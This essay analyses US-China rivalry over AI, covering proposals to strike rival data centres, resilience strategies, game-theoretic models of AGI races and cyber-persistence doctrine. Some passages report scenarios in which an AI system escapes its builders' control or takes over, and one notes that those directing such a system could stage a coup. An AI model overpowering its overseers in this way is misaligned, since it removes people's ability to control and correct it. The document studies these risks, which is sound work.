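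Most headlines presented this as advice to attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the strikes a recommendation. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026) reports that Stokes thinks Washington must be ready to destroy the infrastructure if a Chinese breakthrough is near. That goes beyond his summary, but Stokes did want officials to prepare for the possibility, and a government that plans an attack is closer to launching it than a government that has never considered one. Planning can also lead to restraint, as it did in 1964.

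The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea reckless because it risked a war between two nuclear powers over what data centres might do. His objection is strong, and parts of Stokes's summary support it. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, that it is not yet as central a goal for China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and that its arrival might be "neither discrete nor observable". If so, an attack could target a project that was not seeking AGI, to prevent dominance that AGI might not bring.

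Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of the think tank, later became a senior White House official, and warned that extreme ideas could enter policy the same way. It also predicted that the global digital order would collapse once any country could label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat. The commentary was not a Chinese government statement, and three weeks later the two governments announced their AI dialogue. But a Chinese planner who read it would have one more reason to hide or protect data centres.

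Stokes discusses the United States as the state that has fallen behind, although it currently leads in frontier models. If Beijing adopted any standard that American officials wrote for when an attack would be justified, that standard would apply first to American laboratories. TechRadar makes a similar point by asking whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres to preserve itself.

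### When a government would strike

An attack makes sense to a leader only if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it risks. Let b be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will gain a dangerous advantage, and D the loss if it does. Let k be the share of that danger an attack would remove, w the added chance of war from attacking, and W the loss from that war. If the attack has no other drawbacks, it looks worthwhile when b × k × D is greater than w × W.

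Suppose b is 0.4, k is 0.5 and D is 100, so the attack is worth 20. If a war between nuclear powers would mean a loss of 500, the leader should attack only if the added chance of war is below 4 percent. Few officials are likely to put the risk of bombing a nuclear power's homeland that low. They might put the risk of covert sabotage that low, which makes hacking a far more likely choice than missiles.

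The result depends heavily on what the leader fears. If the rival would gain only markets and influence, and D is 20, the attack is worth 4 and the tolerable risk of war falls to 0.8 percent. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. If D were as high as 500 in that case, the leader could accept a 20 percent risk.

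The value of k depends on what the attacker would do with the delay. Delaying a rival by six months removes little danger unless the attacker can use the time to overtake the rival, strengthen its own defences or reach an agreement, which the rival will be less willing to negotiate after an attack. Because AI leads are often measured in months, a short delay could matter more in AI than it did for nuclear programmes. But if China were seven months behind and its sabotage delayed American laboratories by six months, it would still be behind, and it would face an angry rival with more chips.

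A state could also repeat the attack whenever the rival recovered. Israel and its allies have in effect done this to Iran for more than fifteen years. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both have them, so each new attack between them would carry a risk of nuclear war. Ten attacks with a 2 percent risk each would carry a combined risk of about 18 percent.

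### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller, in the same volume, groups the ways to prevent an attack on AGI development under three headings:

- **Protect.** A state can harden its facilities, conceal them or make its programme easier to repair, so that an attack is less likely to succeed. This reduces k.
- **Threaten.** A state can promise retaliation, which increases w or W for the attacker.
- **Reassure.** A state can offer transparency or shared technology, so that the rival prefers the present situation to an attack. This reduces b or D.

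A state can deter attacks on its AI programme by protecting it or by threatening retaliation, which Snyder called denial and punishment. Threats work best against missiles and bombs, because it is obvious who launched a large physical attack. They work less well against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, for which an attacker can deny responsibility. A threat to use nuclear weapons in response to a ruined training run would also be hard to believe. A state that expects covert sabotage therefore has to rely mainly on protection. Good detection helps with protection, and it also makes retaliation easier to threaten if investigators can usually identify the attacker.

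Reassurance has the commitment problem that Fearon described, because a state can withdraw its promises once it is strong enough. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a partial remedy in the same volume. They think AI is almost impossible to limit by treaty, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to look into both. They propose that leading states and companies agree on visible marks, separate hardware or other standards that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Rivals could then worry less about ordinary data centres. Companies would have a reason to join if governments paid more for products that met the standards or shut out sellers whose products did not.

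A state could still put the wrong mark on a secret project, so the proposal is more useful for preventing mistakes about honest developers than for catching dishonest ones. It also would not help much if the rival feared a commercial model as much as a military one.

Mazarr's proposal that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects has a working precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even in years when their armies fought. The promise is probably easy to keep because both countries have nuclear weapons and neither could disarm the other by bombing the listed sites. An AI agreement might hold for similar reasons if neither side thought one data centre decisive. It would be weakest when one side believed the other was about to pull far ahead,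 which is the situation it is meant for.

### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not stop its progress for long, and would develop counters to any AI-enabled weapons a rival fielded. They intend the strategy to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

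Mazarr calls his own strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the promise of restraint, it has three parts:

- The United States would invest heavily in intelligence on foreign AI, which he expects to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. The same effort would look for signs of accidents and help identify attackers.
- It would keep developing and using AI, so that no rival gained a significant lead and its leaders never felt desperate.
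- It would build resilience, the centre of the strategy, by dispersing and defending its data centres and by preparing power grids, hospitals and the public to cope with disruption.

Mazarr wants resilience to play the role in AI that guaranteed retaliation played in nuclear deterrence. A rival would gain little by attacking a state that could absorb the attack and still respond with a wide range of tools. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre that survives a strike does not by itself threaten the attacker. Retaliation would have to come from elsewhere, such as cyber forces, sanctions or conventional weapons.

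Both strategies are almost the opposite of MAIM. MAIM's supporters want each side to be able to stop the other's project, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want each side to know that it could survive the other's success. A state that could survive a rival's success has less need to attack its project. But if AGI could break through any defence soon after it arrived, resilience would come too late, and the case for MAIM would be stronger.

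Part of this resilience would be worth having even if nobody ever attacked. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Brian Jackson, RAND, 2026) argues that accidents and misuse will regularly reduce what countries gain from AI, so a country that manages them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. For example, a leader that gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents keeps 60, while a slower country that gains 85 and loses 15 keeps 70. Jackson is writing about AI incidents, not sabotage by a rival, but backup systems, trained staff and quick repairs help with both. A government can therefore justify these measures without naming an enemy, which makes them less provocative.

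### Whether hardening reassures or alarms

Protecting a data centre lowers k, the rival's chance of destroying it, but may raise b by convincing the rival that something dangerous is going on inside. The rival becomes less likely to attack only if k falls by a larger factor than b rises.

| The rival's view of the project | b | k | Value of attacking, if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hardening | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 |
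| After light hardening that arouses suspicion | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 |
| After heavy hardening that arouses more suspicion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 |

With these numbers, light hardening is worse than none, and heavy hardening helps even though the rival's suspicion has doubled. A state also has to pass through light hardening, the middle row, to reach heavy hardening, and a rival that expects it to get there may attack before the work is finished.

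Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows that secrecy and physical protection can make other governments more suspicious of a programme while also making it harder to attack. Iran dug the plant into a mountain and did not declare it until shortly before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in 2009. This made other governments more suspicious, and President Obama said that the plant's size and layout did not fit a peaceful programme. But the mountain also kept the plant safe from Israel's aircraft, and attacking it in 2025 required the heaviest bombs in the American arsenal. The protection probably delayed an attack for years but did not prevent one.

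Missile silos and submarines alarmed the superpowers less than Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow alarmed other states. Each superpower accepted that the other already had nuclear weapons and would keep them, whereas other states still hoped to stop Iran's programme. Similarly, how much a hardened data centre alarms a rival will depend on whether the rival has accepted that the centre's owner will have very strong AI.

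The methods also differ in how suspicious they look. Spare transformers, backup copies and work spread over several known sites protect a project without hiding anything. Moving a training run underground or to a secret site hides it from the rival, who is left to imagine the worst. Mazarr includes concealment among his protective measures, but this works against the reassurance he also wants. Dispersal to sites the rival knows about would fit his strategy better, although it would make each site's purpose harder to judge.

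A country can protect its population without protecting its AI projects. If its power grid, banks and hospitals could withstand a stronger rival's cyberattacks, it would lose less by falling behind (a lower D), so it would have less reason to attack. Its AI projects would be no harder to sabotage than before, so supporters of MAIM could accept such measures too.

Even this kind of protection can alarm a rival if only one side has it. A country that no cyberattack could hurt would have less to fear from retaliation, so its rival might suspect it of preparing to attack, much as each superpower worried about the other's missile shield. Fixes to widely used software largely avoid this problem because both countries can install them once the developer publishes them.

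## Racing to get there first

A state that can neither deter a rival's AI project nor safely attack it can still try to finish first. Racing is a form of direct contest because it doesn't need the rival's consent, though the rival can respond by racing too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racing state as one whose decisions about advanced AI serve mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow developers elsewhere. By this definition, a government that builds power stations for data centres and helps its firms sell software is competing but may not be racing.

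### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the case for it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would give a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who gains that advantage, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. The best-known advocate of racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake.

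The most persuasive argument for racing is that if China keeps racing whatever the United States does, American restraint removes neither the danger of a Chinese lead nor the danger of a badly controlled Chinese system. In each of the published models described below, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too.

A lead would also give its holder something to bargain with, while a state that is behind has little to offer and no time to spare for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do more safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

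Some advocates add that speed helps safety research. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems by studying them, and a capable enough AI could do some of the research itself. If the benefits of AGI include cures for diseases and rapid growth, people also gain by getting them earlier.

Sarah Kreps sees a long period of uncertainty as the main danger. In the 2025 volume to which Fearon and Mueller also contributed, she argues that racing could make the world more stable by shortening that period. Whether it would depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk of war. If misjudgement creates a 5 percent risk of war each year, the combined risk is about 26 percent over six years of uncertainty and about 14 percent over three. But if racing doubles the yearly risk to 10 percent, the combined risk over three years is about 27 percent, no lower than over six years without racing.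 The argument also depends on the uncertainty ending at a definite point. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, racing would only bring the next unclear step sooner.

### What Washington and Beijing say they are doing

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But its opening pages describe the prize as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of the plan's measures remove regulation, speed up data centre construction and promote exports of American AI.

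The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. President Trump has said little about AGI specifically. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him proclaiming in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also point out that his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip sales to China, which a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do.

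Chinese policy documents put more weight on using AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 call for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In July 2025, days after the White House published its own AI plan, Beijing released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that calls for international cooperation.

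Both governments publicly say they want to lead in AI, but neither has published a plan to reach AGI first regardless of expense or risk. Public documents are weak evidence about secret projects, though, and strategists on each side will also consider what the other could do.

### When both sides race against their own wishes

Two states can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when this happens. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. They choose once, and neither knows the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

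- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- c is the cost to each country if AGI arrives while at least one of them is accelerating. It covers misuse, loss of control and war.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, but accelerating also imposes the cost c on both countries. The country therefore gains from accelerating against a baseline rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

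With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the head start is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is larger.

| The country's choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate, c = 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Baseline, c = 25 | 60 | 19 |
| Accelerate, c = 25 | 51 | 35 |

When c is 10, each country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 25, each country does better to match its rival, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable, which makes this a coordination game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here.

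In the coordination game, each country's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. Let q be its confidence that the rival will hold back. When the shared cost c is 25, holding back earns a country 9 more than accelerating if the rival also holds back (60 against 51) and 16 less if the rival accelerates (19 against 35). Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff when 9q is greater than 16(1 − q), which requires q to be above 64 percent. In general, q must be greater than the value of the head start divided by c, so a shared cost of 100 would lower the threshold to 16 percent.

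In the model, governments could also make restraint more stable by agreeing to share the benefits of AGI. If such an agreement raised B from 20 to 60, the head start would be worth only 8, and restraint would be stable even with c = 10. Abraham and colleagues put most weight on verification, because in all their games a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate.

Two of the model's assumptions may misstate how hard restraint is. The first is that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but one country that thinks the risks are low is enough to start a race. If Washington believes the cost c is 10, it accelerates whatever Beijing does, and Beijing accelerates in reply even if it believes c is 25. The second is that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that c is 10 when one country races and 30 when both do, because two careless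 projects are more dangerous than one. Racing alone still gives the highest payoff, 66, but a country whose rival is already racing now gets 34 by holding back and only 30 by racing too. The game becomes Chicken, in which each side wants to be the first to commit to racing so that the other gives way. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic under their own assumptions, but they note that a cost that rises with the number of racers would change the game.

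### Racing over many rounds

Governments revise their pace over time, so in a second version of the model the two countries choose again in every round. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and until it arrives each country earns some return from ordinary progress in AI.

Repetition lets each country promise to hold back as long as the other does and to accelerate for good if the other ever cheats. In this example, c is again 10, the value at which a single choice leads to a race, p is 0.9, and, for simplicity, ordinary returns are the same at either pace. A country that secretly accelerates gets a head start for one round before its rival notices. The head start is worth 16 if AGI arrives in that round, but the chance of that is only 10 percent, so the expected gain is 1.6. The race that follows lowers the cheater's payoff by 10, so cheating leaves it worse off.

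The promise fails if the rival takes too long to notice cheating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the gain from k rounds of unnoticed racing is 16 × (1 − 0.9^k). This reaches 9.8 after nine rounds and 10.4 after ten, so inspections that catch a cheat within nine rounds are good enough. But if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the gain is 8 after one round and 12 after two, so inspectors must catch a cheat within one round. An agreement that is safe while AGI seems distant can therefore break down as AGI gets closer, even if the inspections are no worse.

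Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know when the last round will be. Neither has any reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same applies to every earlier round.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage and first models the United States and China in a single encounter. Mutual cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. For illustration, suppose each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages alone gets 12 and leaves the other with 2. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race, but in Root's game both countries carry out sabotage and end up worse off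 than if they had cooperated.

Root then adds new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation and can do so in the model of Abraham and colleagues. One possible explanation is that repetition does little to restrain rivals who think a single round could be decisive. With the illustrative numbers, the threat of permanent retaliation deters sabotage if each country values the next round at least 29 percent as much as the present one. If a breakthrough weapon raises the reward for sabotaging alone from 12 to 40, that threshold rises to 86 percent.

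In his last version, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These shared risks could make cooperation possible. If they lower each side's payoff by another 0.5 for every round in which either sabotages, sabotaging alone yields only 9.5 by the fifth round, less than the 10 from cooperating. With these numbers, the two countries would have a reason to stop only after several rounds of sabotage.

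### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan disputes the idea that a large enough danger makes rivals careful. Tan models the end of a race, when two states could each deploy AGI. The system has value V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose D, whichever of them deployed it. In the starkest version of the model, the first state to deploy takes all of V.

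A state can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I if it deploys first and −(1 − π)D if its rival does. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so the state does better to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If V = 100, D = 100, I = 1 and π = 0.5, the expected payoff from deploying is 50 − 50 − 1 = −1, so a state with no rival would not deploy. But a state that thinks its rival will deploy expects to lose 50 if it doesn't deploy and only 1 if it does, so it deploys. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 102, and if D were 1,000 it would run from 2 to 1,002.

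Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy and a state that waits loses nothing. The state should strike only if the value of winning is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. The table uses I = 1 and D = 100.

| π | Value needed for a nuclear first strike | Value needed to deploy AGI in a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |
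| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 12 | about 1 |

The contrast comes from what Tan assumes about the rival. In his nuclear case the rival does nothing if the state waits, and in his AGI case the rival is certain to deploy. A nuclear state that was sure its enemy was about to strike would also gain little by waiting, which is why strategists worried so much about vulnerable missiles. If q is again the state's confidence that its rival will hold back, the value needed to deploy is (I + q(1 − π)D)/π, so D drops out only when q is zero. With π = 0.5, the value needed is 2 when q is zero, 12 when q is 10 percent and 52 when q is 50 percent.

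This matters for Tan's prediction that "warning shots", accidents short of catastrophe, will not slow a race because they only raise estimates of D. With q at 10 percent, increasing D from 100 to 1,000 raises the value needed from 12 to 102, so with even slight trust, a frightening accident could make states more careful.

Tan would answer that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That reasonably describes the last days before two rivals deploy, but it fits less well when one state is months ahead. Tan agrees that a leader able to verify that its rival was not ready could decide on the merits whether to deploy. Delay also gives researchers time to make the system safer. Suppose the rival needs six more months, and by then its system's chance of being safe will have risen from 50 to 60 percent. The state's loss from waiting then falls from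 50 to 40, and the value needed to justify deploying rises from 2 to 22.

His model also assumes that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. That is true of human extinction, but an accident that mainly wrecked the deploying country's power grid and banks would give its government an added reason to be careful. If the deploying state would lose 10 more than its rival, the value needed to deploy rises from 2 to 12.

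In one of Tan's extensions, a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own system is 50 percent likely to be safe and the rival's 40 percent, and D is 100, deploying first seems to save 10 in expected losses. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even a system worth nothing. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. If each state thinks it is the more careful one, both have this reason to rush.

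Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit, but the deposit would have to be twice D to match the harm to both states, and he concedes nobody could pay that. Alternatively, the rivals could agree in advance to share the gains. If the state that comes second gets a quarter of the value, the threshold for deploying doubles, and if it gets half, going first brings no advantage. With π = 0.5, the second state would need about 49.5 percent for private decisions to match what is best for both, and few governments would accept that split while they expected to win.

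### How racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument, as racers do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about surviving. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

The most immediate danger is war. If an American project would neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Three things could prevent an attack, but each has a serious drawback. Rivals might not have noticed what is at stake, but then they are not racing and there is no need to race them. The United States could try to hide the project, but this is unlikely to work with data centres on that scale. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time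 to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because the leader's advantage shrinks if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot.

A state that got through this stage could still lose control of its system, because one strong enough to overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead would probably be decisive only if capabilities grew very fast, which is also when researchers would have the least time to work out how to control the systems.

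Even a controlled system could ruin what the race was meant to protect. The few people who directed it, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. This objection applies especially to American advocates of racing, who usually say they want to defend democracy. A state with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers would have about a 50 percent chance of getting past all of them.

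Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that its rival will do the same, so even very imperfect inspections could provide enough assurance.

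Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from a longer list of dangers. Besides war, misuse and a takeover by a badly designed AGI, they list a slow breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do exactly as their owners wish. Because these dangers have different causes, doubting one is little reason to doubt the others, and several could occur after the race is over. They accept that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race. But a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. In the RAND example with c = 25, China would need to be 64 percent confident of American restraint to hold back itself. If it was 70 percent confident, and the White House announced a crash programme to win the race, which lowered that confidence to 50 percent, the announcement would have started the race.

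Rendall and colleagues name three risks in an American race with China: losing it, causing a war and losing control of the technology. They add that AI capability is harder to measure than missile numbers, so a race would make misjudgement in a crisis more likely. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could already end up fighting over.

In an essay in the same volume as Kreps's, Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster, and he stresses the pressure to cut corners. He and Kreps disagree mostly about what happens on the way to AGI. Her argument holds only if the shorter period is no more dangerous per year than a longer one would be. That is unlikely in a race where developers drop safety checks and governments fear a first strike.

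### What a defender of racing can reply

A defender of racing can accept most of these dangers and still argue that mutual restraint is unavailable. Katzke and Futerman's example shows why a cautious government might go ahead. An American president who thinks developing superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and holding back carries a 20 percent risk of an equally disastrous Chinese system, will choose to develop it. The low 11 percent figure for the trust a state needs also depends on payoffs they chose to illustrate the game. The RAND payoffs give 64 percent with c = 25, and with c = 10 no amount of trust is enough. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so the models can show which beliefs lead to a race but not which beliefs are correct.

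Other developers also complicate an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those projects could train a frontier model today, but as computing became cheaper, an agreement would have to bind more than two parties. The other projects are also a problem for racing, since beating China to AGI would not by itself stop them.

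The dispute over inspections is harder to settle. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control usually fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal enough to help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be an exception, because it would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. But MIRI has pointed out that a commercial model can be close to one that does AI research, and Katzke and Futerman concede that inspections would be harder if developers learned to train across many sites or needed far less computing power.

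The argument that a lead gives time for safety works only if the leader uses that time for it. A state with a seven-month lead could spend three months on tests and still be four months ahead, but a state that is racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense will not use any of its lead this way. People who want a lead in order to slow down later are recommending competition now and restraint at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work with an actual government. Aschenbrenner's version requires that China not attack in the meantime, and then either accept American terms or be overthrown with tolerable losses. It also requires Washington to want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little interest in one.

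Safety research needs powerful models, which is a reason to build them at some point. It does not require building them before China does, because two countries that slowed down together would still get the models to study.

Much of the case for racing depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that neither country's work is as secret as the early nuclear programmes were. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies that want lighter regulation, which is a reason to distrust them, though their warnings could still be true.

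A defender of racing may answer that a secret Chinese project would leave no trace in public. If such a project can be hidden, a treaty against it would be hard to enforce, which helps the case for racing. If it needs data centres too large to hide, American satellites should be able to see them, and their absence is good evidence that China is not racing yet. Advocates of a treaty, in turn, cannot rely on the visibility of large data centres for inspections and then ignore what satellites find. Intelligence agencies can investigate whether such a project exists, which is not true of most of the quantities in the models. Their answer could change quickly if Beijing concluded from American speeches that a race had already begun.

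## Constant contest short of war: chips, theft and cyber operations

Most of what the United States and China do to each other over AI falls far short of war. Hackers look for ways into the rival's networks, companies copy the rival's models, and governments decide what the rival may buy. Some American scholars argue that threats cannot win constant contests like these. They think a state should operate continuously against its rivals in cyberspace and reserve deterrence for preventing war.

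### The theory of cyber persistence

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapon, but computer networks keep states in constant contact. A state that holds back until it is attacked therefore leaves its rivals free to act in the meantime. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, summarises their alternative as gaining a continuing advantage through operations rather than the threat of force.

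They developed the argument with Emily Goldman in a 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*. Digital technology keeps changing, and new software brings new flaws. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, an article by the same three writers in The National Interest, argues that a state's security therefore depends on holding the initiative, which means anticipating how rivals will exploit its weaknesses and being able to exploit theirs. The typical move is a fait accompli, in which a hacker uses a flaw and takes what is behind it before the victim can respond. Each operation stays well below the level of an armed attack, but the gains add up.

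Suppose a state will retaliate against any operation that does more than 10 units of harm. A rival whose thefts each do 2 units of harm never triggers the threat, and after 30 successful thefts it has done 60. Lowering the threshold to 1 would not help much, because few people would believe the state would start a conflict over something so small.

Persistent operations directly disrupt attempted thefts. In a simple example, a rival uses 1 unit of resources on each attempt and gains 2 units from each success. If 80 percent of attempts succeed, the rival gains an average of 0.6 units per attempt. If the defender cuts the success rate to 40 percent by disrupting the rival's servers and exposing its tools, the rival loses an average of 0.2 units per attempt. A rival that gives up for this reason has been deterred by denial, which suggests that the theory is mainly an argument against threats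 of punishment rather than against deterrence in general.

### From the theory to American policy

*Persistent Engagement* (Schneider 2019) traces how constant contest in cyberspace became US doctrine. The Obama administration had relied on deterrence, diplomacy and agreed norms, and in 2014 its defence secretary promised restraint in operations outside the government's own networks. Over the same years, Iran attacked American banks, China stole the records of federal employees, and North Korea hacked Sony Pictures. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, announced that it would engage adversaries continuously and as close as possible to the adversaries' operations. The Pentagon called its version "defend forward".

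The command's head, General Paul Nakasone, argued in an NDU Press article (2019) that a persistent force is much more likely to disrupt plots than one that only carries out occasional reconnaissance. Around the 2018 congressional elections, the command reportedly acted against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian online propaganda organisation. Healey and Jenkins (2019) note in *Rough and Ready* that the Pentagon's 2018 strategy still sought to deter adversaries through penalties, including sanctions and indictments.

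The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, likewise combines deterrence and direct contest. Under the heading "Shape Adversary Behavior", the administration promises to defeat adversaries before they enter American networks and to wear down their capabilities, which is direct contest. It also threatens punishment, promising to impose consequences in and beyond cyberspace. The strategy commits the government to securing the data, infrastructure and models behind American AI, but does not specify which acts against them would bring a particular response.

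According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. The strategy proposes giving private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. If an AI developer responded by breaking into a Chinese server, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it.

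### Nye's broader account of deterrence

The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that people expect too much of cyber deterrence because they picture nuclear deterrence, which has to work every time. He compares hacking to crime, which governments keep trying to deter even though they can't prevent all of it. Governments can discourage hacking by denial or by punishment, which need not be another cyberattack. Nye adds entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker, for example by damaging an economy it trades with, and norms, which harm the reputation of attackers who violate them.

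In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, a later column in The Strategist, Nye argued that the new offensive doctrine could reinforce deterrence if the government used it properly, so the government did not have to choose between them.

The main evidence for his side, which Hendrycks and Khoja also cite, is that the American power grid is intact. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned that attackers could shut it down across large parts of the country, but nobody has. Hackers can disrupt a grid, as they did in Ukraine in December 2015, when an attack cut off some 225,000 customers for three to six hours. Ukraine could not threaten the attackers with anything like American retaliation, so the contrast fits the view that vague threats protect the American grid.

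States' restraint in using cyberattacks may have explanations other than deterrence. Nye points out that attackers cannot be sure what a cyberattack will do, how long the effect will last or whether the victim has already repaired the flaw. A state might also prefer to leave its malware in place for a war. Nye mentions reports that Russia and China had planted code in the American grid, and asks whether they meant the Americans to find it, as a deterrent.

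The persistence theorists concede part of the point. In a paper for IDA, they write that threats appear to prevent cyber operations as damaging as an armed attack, but that deterrence fails against the growing volume of harmful activity below that level. They and Nye therefore agree that deterrence can work against an attack on the power grid, and disagree mainly about smaller operations. Chip purchases, distillation and the theft of model weights all fall below the level of an armed attack, unless a government decides that losing a model is as serious as losing a power station.

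### Whether persistent operations reduced attacks

Cyber Command has said that its approach works, according to the Department of War's *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*, but the claim comes from the officer in charge of the operations. Healey and Jenkins found in 2019 that researchers had no standard method for telling whether the policy was suppressing attacks or provoking them. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, Healey (2024) was still calling for better measures and for a way to separate the effects of deterrence from those of better-defended networks.

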